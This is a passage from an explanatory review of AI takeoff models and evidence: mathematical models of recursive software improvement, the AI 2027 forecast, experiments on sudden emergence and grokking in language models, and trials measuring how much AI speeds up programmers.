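Their method uses past research differently from Yudkowsky's sceptics. It compares software progress with the growth of research effort, because the pace of progress alone is little guide to whether it would accelerate once automated. Suppose software in a slow field doubles every ten years while research effort doubles every twenty. Its *ρ* is 2, so progress would accelerate if the research were automated. A fast field in which software doubles every six months and research effort every three months has a *ρ* of 0.5,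 so its progress would slow down if automated.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this inference the conventional model and, as its title indicates, is about how much research people or AIs can do in parallel. This matters because growth rates determine only the ratio of *λ* to *β*, which is *ρ*, and not the size of either. If *ρ* is 2, the exponent is 1.5 when *λ* is 1 and 1.1 when *λ* is 0.2. If the first doubling takes one year, growth becomes infinite after about three and a half years in the first case and fifteen in the second, though both fit the same history.

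### How large and how long an explosion might be

The initial speed of progress also matters. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. The compute used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million such systems would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

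If the first doubling takes a month and *ρ* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, and progress would then slow further. Eth and Davidson thought leading AI systems were already improving at very roughly this yearly rate, counting gains from better hardware and higher spending. So even a fizzle could bring a year of rapid progress, starting from AI that can already do its makers' jobs.

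If *ρ* is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. According to the equation, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months. Something would stop this, but the model can't be used to predict how far software can improve before then.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to include that limit. They ran many simulations, varying three uncertain quantities: the initial speedup in software progress (a factor of 2 to 32), the starting value of *ρ* (0.4 to 3.6), and the efficiency gain possible before software reached its limits (a factor of a million to ten thousand trillion). They estimated about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years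 of progress into that time.

The limits are the weakest of these inputs. Davidson estimated them by interviewing people about how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's and asking others to review the results. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he agreed that the uncertainty was much wider than the range used in the simulations. A wider range would raise the estimated probability of very dramatic explosions, so 20 percent is not a safe upper estimate.

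Besides improving software, AI could design better chips, and robots and automated factories could produce more of them. These feedback loops need laboratories, machines and buildings, so each cycle would probably take longer than in the software loop.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and economic feedback loops in one model. In the model, progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

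Two feedback loops that would each die out alone can sustain growth together. Suppose each software improvement leads to 0.8 more software improvements and 0.3 chip improvements, and each chip improvement leads to 0.8 more chip improvements and 0.3 software improvements. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 others, so the process grows.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, AI automated all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth became singular within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this as long as AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and people who expect a slow takeoff doubt that the last tasks will be quick to automate.

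### The AI 2027 takeoff model

In the *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland guessed how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI, and then how many times faster research would go with the AI available at each milestone. They used these guesses instead of starting from a single exponent.

The model starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the programming in AI research. The next milestones are an AI that matches the best human researchers, one that greatly surpasses them, and a general superintelligence. The table uses the forecast's central guesses. The last column assumes that the speed-up rises exponentially as the work proceeds.

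| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

On these figures, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The authors stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and nobody has data on how long people would need to build a superintelligence. The result also depends heavily on the speed-ups. If the speed-up stopped rising at 25 times, the last two stages would take about four and a half years.

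At a speed-up of 2,000 times, a year's research takes less than four and a half hours, which no laboratory could manage with training runs that take months. The forecast therefore holds only if AI greatly shortens the runs or makes progress without them. Lifland and colleagues later built the AI Futures Model, which uses equations to describe how AI takes over coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

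### What a single measure of progress leaves out

Jones's equation measures research labour as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models, a conclusion that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls implausible.

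One model divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency works like population growth, in that it adds more work on the tasks AI can already do. If AI can do nine of ten necessary tasks, making it a thousand times as efficient at those nine still leaves people to do the tenth.

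Ord also says that models in which *A* stands for efficiency describe a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower limit on the speed of progress, because an AI could work on its intelligence as well as its efficiency, and would presumably choose the best mix. But this limit holds only if AI can already do all the research, as those models assume. Until then, the tasks it can't do could make progress slower than the models imply.

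There is also little evidence that returns measured in one period apply in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes future work to measure returns when the economy is not growing steadily, use data to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and run surveys and field experiments inside leading AI companies. Growth would be very unsteady during a takeoff, so estimates from calmer years might not hold. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has independently validated the most influential takeoff models. They want outsiders to test the assumptions, vary the inputs and compare the predictions with what happens, as researchers do with climate models.

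### Improvement in rounds

All the equations above treat improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI has to design, train or test something before anyone benefits. Ord shows that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose each round adds the square of the current level. If improvement were continuous, this would be *r* = 2, and the level would reach infinity in a finite time. With separate rounds, a level of 1 becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, more than 3 million. If each round lasts six months, that takes two and a half years. The growth is far faster than exponential, but the level is finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds have happened, each adding a finite amount.

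The same reasoning works for any gain per round. Growth can be singular only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, so a fixed generation time, or any minimum above zero, rules it out.

The rounds of improvement also have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about computers, the total time is finite. But if the rounds take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit.

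Ord turns this into a theorem. Let *T*ₙ be the time the *n*th round takes and Δ*A*ₙ the improvement it brings. Growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The sum of all the *T*ₙ is finite.
- The sum of all the Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The second, the boundlessness condition, requires only that ability eventually passes every level. The gains can stay the same from round to round or even shrink slowly.

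Two of his examples show that the conditions are separate. In the first, each round multiplies ability by 2^*A*, and the *n*th round takes 1/*n* as long as the first. Growth is not singular because the rounds do not shorten fast enough. In the second, the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to ability, but growth is singular because the rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01.

If the first round takes a month and ability starts at 1, ability in the first loop reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two months. In the same time, ability in the second loop rises by about 2, and it takes more than eight years to reach the singularity. The singularity therefore does not by itself make the second loop more dangerous. The theorem describes what would happen if a loop went on forever. The speed over any particular few years depends on the actual gain and duration of each round.

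The idea that each round of improvement takes less time than the last is older than the current models. Yudkowsky's version closely resembles one that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, published in 1985. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that computers need not improve exponentially for this to work. It is enough for the *n*th generation to be *n*² times as fast as the first, but *n* times as fast is too slow.

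### A worked example

Suppose AI ability doubles in every round and the first round takes six months. Every round might take six months, or each might be 20 percent shorter than the last. In a third case, the rounds shorten by 20 percent each time until they reach a minimum of one month, perhaps because nobody can train and test a new model any faster.

| Time since start | Rounds fixed at 6 months | Each round 20% shorter | 20% shorter, but at least 1 month |
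|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 18 months | 8 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 128 times | 128 times |
| 26 months | 16 times | 512 times | 512 times |
| 30 months | 32 times | infinite | 8,192 times |
| 38 months | 64 times | | about 2 million times |

After 26 months, rounds of fixed length have produced four doublings, and shortening rounds have produced nine. Each round brings the same improvement in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the generation time. In the third column, infinitely many rounds would take 30 months in total, so the growth is singular, meaning it would become infinite in a finite time. If each round must last at least one month, growth settles at one doubling a month.

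This last case is very fast, though not singular. Ability grows 4,096-fold every year, compared with fourfold under fixed six-month rounds. Showing that growth cannot be singular therefore doesn't show that takeoff will be slow. Ord himself warns that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, and many of the dangers would follow even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

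Generation time is also different from doubling time. A six-month round that quadruples ability has a doubling time of three months. If successive six-month rounds improved ability by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time would fall from six months to about three weeks, but the generation time would stay at six months. Anyone who tracked only the doubling time might think that the rounds were getting shorter.

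### Which loops can be short

Ord gives examples of loops on very different time scales. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method of printing the finest circuits on chips, might take decades. Better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, in seconds.

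He expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold might get better results for a while, but the model itself doesn't change. Similarly, the prompt neutrons in Chicago were fast but could not sustain the reaction alone.

Training runs can get shorter, though. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes thirty times as efficient, and a company could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. They argue that if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last, the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. They also note that companies choose how long to train, and would choose shorter runs if their models went out of date within weeks.

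Ord agrees that generation times could fall by a substantial factor, but thinks each loop probably has a minimum. If each round then improves ability by a fixed proportion, he expects a takeoff to have these phases:

- In phase 0, people do all the research and ability grows exponentially at the old pace.
- In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work, which shortens the rounds and makes growth faster than exponential.
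- In phase 2, AI does all the work and the rounds are as short as they can be. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- In phase 3, ability approaches a limit and levels off.

The limit in phase 3 might come from silicon chips, from neural networks as a method, from missing training data or from some weakness in the AI that started the process. A takeoff could therefore be extremely fast and still end well short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

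On this account, both sides of the argument about research speed are partly right. The decades of human research belong to phase 0, so we cannot infer from them how short the rounds will become. But the rounds still consist of research, and the parts that nobody can shorten set the speed of phase 2.

### What measurements can show

A company can use these phases to measure phenomenon speed by recording how long each round takes and how much better the resulting AI is, much as Fermi's team could time the growth of its reaction. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which a model learns from problems whose answers a computer can check.

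Records of how long each round of AI research takes, and how large its gains are, could count against either a fast or a slow takeoff. If AI did a growing share of the research but rounds still took six months and brought the same gains, that would count against a fast takeoff. If rounds shortened from six months to three and then to six weeks, and the gains didn't shrink, a forecast based on the old pace would be wrong.

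In the worked example, the loop with a one-month minimum and the loop without one have identical records for the first 26 months, so those records could not show how the process ends. A company that had seen nine rounds, each 20 percent shorter than the last, could not tell from those rounds alone whether the tenth would be shorter too. It would need to know what takes up the time in a round and whether anyone could speed that part up.

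The continuous equations have the same problem. In Ord's more general version, the rate of improvement is any function *f*(*A*) of the level reached, and growth is singular if

∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*)

is finite when taken from the starting level to infinity, with *f*(*A*) positive throughout. The integral adds up the time needed for every small gain, including gains far beyond anything observed so far. Measurements over a finite range cover only part of it. Strong returns now could fade later, and weak returns could be followed by stronger ones.

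Growth can also speed up without reaching a singularity. Suppose AI improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, ability would follow roughly *e*^(0.05*t*²), where *t* is in months, which grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. The standard equation would nevertheless suggest a singularity from the same figures.

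Ord still counts a measured *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an *r* below 1 as some evidence against it. But near the threshold, tiny differences in *r* have very large effects, and measurements of AI ability are rough. People preparing for the next two years have a somewhat easier problem, because they only need to know whether the rounds can keep shortening for that long.

### The choice of scale

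Measuring the gain per round requires a scale of ability, and Ord warns that the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. In chess's Elo ratings, for example, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about a third each year.

Because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, the program has an *r* of 0 on one scale and 1 on the other. A claim that returns to AI research are above or below 1 therefore means little without a stated scale. The efficiency models partly avoid this problem by counting only how many AI researchers a given amount of compute can run, which leaves out the researchers' intelligence.

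The same gains in reliability can look like slowing or accelerating progress, depending on the measure. Suppose successive versions of an AI make a mistake in one task out of ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. Their success rates are 90, 99 and 99.9 percent, which looks like progress slowing to a halt. The average number of tasks per mistake is 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks explosive. If a later version never made a mistake, the first measure would reach 100 percent and the second would reach infinity, although nothing about the AI itself would have become infinite.

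Ord thinks the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a similar weakness. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks of the kind tested, however long they were, but it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

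Whether growth is singular does not depend on the scale, because if ability grows without limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. But growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and slower on the other. The generation time is easier to agree on, because a six-month round takes six months on any scale.

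## Experiments on whether AI abilities appear suddenly

Researchers can look for an AI threshold like the Chicago pile's by training a model a little longer or making it a little larger, then testing what it can do. If abilities sometimes appear suddenly as training increases steadily, steady growth in compute would not guarantee smooth progress.

### The reports of 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its average error, called the loss, usually falls smoothly and predictably as developers spend more compute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected skills that did not seem to follow this pattern. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

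Researchers compared AI models' test scores with the number of arithmetic operations in each model's training run. On some tests, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of training-run sizes and then rose well above it.

| Test | Model that first did well | Parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
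| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 failed the word-sense test even at its largest size, and its makers suspected a flaw in its basic design. Google's PaLM later passed because it was larger, without the changes they had suggested.

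These jumps are less precise than they look, because developers had trained only a few models of each kind. The PaLM model that passed used about ten times as much compute as the next smaller one, so the ability may have developed gradually between those two sizes. Wei and colleagues also warned that the thresholds were not fixed. Better training data could give a smaller model the same ability, much as purer graphite would have let Fermi's team build a smaller pile.

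### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a correct answer needs *L* tokens, its chance of a perfect answer is about

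*p*^*L*

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they aren't, but the formula still produced curves much like the published ones.

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
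| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 85% | 42.5 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

As a model's accuracy per step rises smoothly, the rate at which it completes the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. At 80 percent accuracy per step, the model would need about 70,000 attempts on average to succeed once, so it would almost always score zero on a test with a thousand tasks.

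Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as the most likely, so on a question with two options, raising that option's probability from 49 to 51 percent can raise the score from zero to one.

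Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six of their tasks, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the test score had not moved. But they pointed out that this improvement could not be used to predict the size at which the score would rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the reply fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

The reply is less reassuring about takeoff than it sounds, because the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A program that needs 50 correct lines may be useless with 49. Similarly, AI systems could go from almost never finishing a research project to finishing most of them while improving steadily at each step. Forecasters could see this coming, but only if they measured the steps and not just finished projects.

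The example also shows how one new skill could cause a real jump. If a model that gets 80 percent of steps right learned to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step would rise to 98 percent. Its chance of finishing a 50-step task would rise from almost zero to 36 percent.

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) found a late change in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained a small network, with about 400,000 parameters, on half the entries in a table of arithmetic and tested it on the rest. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn any pattern from the training entries.

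In a run on division with 97 numbers, the network memorised the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little ability to fill in the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to do so almost perfectly. Power and colleagues called this late move from memorising to generalising "grokking".

On these figures, the change came late but was not especially quick, since the climb could have taken up to nine-tenths of the run. It looks abrupt on a chart that gives every tenfold increase in steps the same width. The delay also depended on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network had barely enough examples, removing another 1 percent of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, the two scores rose more or less together.

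Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined what happened inside such a network during the wait. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. Its score on the remaining pairs stayed low for roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100 percent.

The researchers worked out that the finished network turned each number into an angle, added the angles and read the answer off a circle. They could then track this method separately from the memorised answers by removing one or the other from the network and measuring how much worse it did. The circle method had been developing gradually long before the score rose. The score jumped only when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the method.

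There was a gradual warning, but Nanda and colleagues could measure it only because they had already worked out how the finished network operated. Nobody could use their method to watch for an ability that no network has yet acquired.

Sudden jumps in ability may not always come with gradual warning signs. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network can get stuck in a poor solution until random variation in training knocks it out. In this account, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the number of examples per training step divided by the size of each adjustment. Doubling the number of examples would roughly square the wait, turning 100 steps into 10,000. If a network escapes only by chance, its internal state just before the jump may look much like its state long before. The evidence comes mainly from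 a minimal model, so it is unclear how often this happens in larger networks.

### Sudden gains in pretraining

Newer experiments have looked for jumps in ability that remain when researchers avoid all-or-nothing scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks of each size. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

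At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly couldn't. The chance of being in the successful group rose gradually with size. If that chance rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent over five sizes, a developer who trains one network of each size will probably see a sudden jump in ability somewhere, even though the chance rises steadily. No network with fewer than three layers succeeded, so there was also a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

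Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure of error. They found the same split in a language model with 500 million parameters, which they partly reset 80 times and retrained on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, nearly all the copies failed to answer in the required format. With 10 percent, the copies split into two groups, and with more than 20 percent, they all learned the format. A model three times as large learned it every time with 10 percent.

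Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed individual models through training. They used Pythia models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training.

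The probability a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, the copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1 percent of the run. Probability is a continuous measure, so strict scoring cannot explain the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the ability's sudden appearance to attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens affect its next prediction. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the copy of the model that could do the task and put them into the previous copy, which recovered most of the missing ability. In a separate artificial task, they biased a network towards the right attention pattern from the start. It then learned smoothly and almost at once, because the delay had come from the difficulty of finding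 which tokens mattered.

These are narrow skills in small models, but some sudden changes seem to be common. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models. Every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

Even if each skill appears suddenly, a model's overall loss can fall smoothly, because it averages over a huge number of skills that appear at different times.

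### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. All-or-nothing scoring can cause a jump in ability as well as exaggerate one, because the score is also the training signal. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Once it succeeds occasionally, training makes success more frequent, which gives the model more successes to learn from.

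Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether abilities appear suddenly, using puzzles in a programming language they had invented. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. They then temporarily gave partial credit, which improved the model's programs but produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to pass or fail, the model solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, then quickly learned to solve nearly all of them. On a harder set of puzzles, the same method never produced a complete solution.

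Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of when such jumps happen. In their simplified model, the training signal from problems with *L* steps is roughly proportional to

Δ^*L* (1 − Δ)

where Δ is close to the chance of getting one step right. If Δ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the signal from 5-step problems grows about fourfold. The signal from 45-step problems grows about 60 billion-fold, having been almost nothing before. Long problems are therefore useless for training until shorter ones have made each step reliable.

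This predicts smooth progress if the training problems include every level of difficulty, and long waits if there are large gaps between levels. Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to multiply. When the smaller model practised on numbers of every length from three to nine digits, it learned each length soon after the one before. With wider gaps between the lengths, progress stalled for long periods, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero through all 1,000 training steps.

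AI research includes problems of many sizes, from fixing a bug to designing a new kind of network, so this result gives some support to Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. The support would be weaker if there were a large gap between the hardest problems AI can practise on and those that matter most for building a better AI.

The closest match to the pile's critical threshold comes from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which examines training with an unreliable checker. It defines *J* as the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that passes 90 percent of correct programs and 20 percent of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.7. If *J* is above zero, correct answers gradually take over, and if it is below zero, wrong ones do. In experiments on programming tasks, the boundary was at zero, as the theory predicted. Above zero, the checker's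 errors mainly slow learning. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the checker can therefore reverse the eventual result, but the process is slow there, as it is in the pile.

### Training steps and calendar time

By 2026, the evidence did not fully support either side of the original dispute. The way tests were scored explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but some narrow abilities do appear suddenly within a training run, even when measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that an ability may emerge suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. It also warns that testing a partly trained model gives only limited assurance about the finished one.

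These experiments measure jumps against training steps, model size or compute instead of dates, so their results don't translate directly into the speed of takeoff. Suppose an ability appears when compute rises tenfold. If a company's largest training run uses four times as much compute each year, that increase takes about twenty months. But in a two-month run of 143,000 steps, a change that takes 1,000 steps is over in ten hours. People outside the company would see neither process. On the day the company released the new model, they would see that it had an ability the old one lacked.

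A sudden gain in one skill would also usually do little for AI research, which requires many skills. The exception is the last skill AI lacks for building its successor. Even if that skill were narrow, learning it would let AI build the successor without people.

The larger limitation is that none of these systems was improving its own successor. A network that grokked division did not become better at training networks. Reinforcement learning comes closer, since a model's successes help it succeed more often, but in these experiments people wrote the puzzles and the training program. Sun and colleagues' model stopped improving when it could solve nearly every puzzle in the set. An AI doing AI research would also change how it learned, and no experiment on arithmetic tables or puzzles shows how much faster that would make the next round of improvement.

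## Experiments on how much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems already help people write programs and run experiments, so researchers can measure the early stages of the feedback loop. They can measure how much faster people finish a task or a whole project with AI, or how much faster AI itself improves. Takeoff depends directly only on the last of these, which is the hardest to test because there is no AI industry working without AI tools to compare with the real one. Most of the experiments measure how much faster people finish tasks.

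### Why a faster task may barely speed up a project

Amdahl's law also applies when one task gets faster instead of more workers sharing it. If a fraction *f* of the work on a project becomes *g* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *g*)

If coding takes up half of a 100-day project and becomes ten times as fast, the coding takes 5 days and everything else still takes 50, so the project finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

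The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But a researcher who can get a program written in minutes may test an idea instead of spending a week thinking about it. Economists describe such shifts with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. When *σ* is 0, more of one can't make up for less of the other at all, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without wheels. When *σ* is above 1, the two are fairly good substitutes.

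Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a formula for people who divide their time between coding and other work in the best possible way:

(*f g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *f*)^(1/(*σ* − 1))

When *σ* is 0, this is the same as the simpler formula. When *σ* is 1, it becomes *g*^*f*. If coding is half the work, the results are:

| *σ* | Overall speed-up if coding is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if coding is instant |
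|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | no limit |

A tenfold speed-up in coding could therefore make research less than twice as fast or more than five times as fast.

### Randomised trials with programmers

The best-known trial of task speed found that AI made people slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI tools for, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

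The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20 percent of their time, but tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about these programmers using the tools of early 2025. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where people often write new code instead of maintaining a program they know well. But the programmers' mistake about their own speed matters for other studies, because many estimates of AI's usefulness come from asking people how much it helps them.

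METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported on more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part before. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 percent less time (with an uncertainty range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

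METR considers even these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty.

Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two longer tasks that together take 40 hours without AI and four hours with it. AI would cut his total working time from 80 hours to 44. If he kept the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial would show no time saved by AI.

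METR therefore thinks its results probably understate the benefit, though it can't say by how much. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some people away. Other participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR could assign each person to work either always or never with AI, which would stop them from choosing tasks this way, but even more people might then refuse to take part.

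Another method is to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI asked three AI models to do this for changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's output would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. This suggests some very large gains, but it relies on the AI models' estimates, and a change submitted on one day may have taken several days to write.

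### From more code to finished software

Larger studies use company records or public code instead of random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to check before they become part of the program. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked everyone to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

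The average active programmer at one company went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise may have had causes other than AI. Researchers compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected the whole company in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12 percent when programmers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

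The size of this effect is uncertain because programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Programmers may use AI more when they have more work, as well as getting more done because they use it. Two other methods, which compared new users only with people who had not yet started, found gains of about 14 and 18 percent, but the evidence for both gains was weak. He and colleagues think these methods miss much of an effect that grows with use.

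The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company dealt with this mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, though this is a crude test of quality.

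This complicates the simple formula, because the company automated part of the slow step when it became a problem. Anyone who uses the formula to forecast AI research has to consider how long people will keep doing the remaining work. But the company was a favourable case, because it let programmers use as much AI as they liked, and AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. The gains were also larger in newer code, at 44 percent, than in older code, where the estimate was an uncertain 12 percent.

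A finished pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output from single lines of code to published software. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

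| Measure of output | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved groups of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
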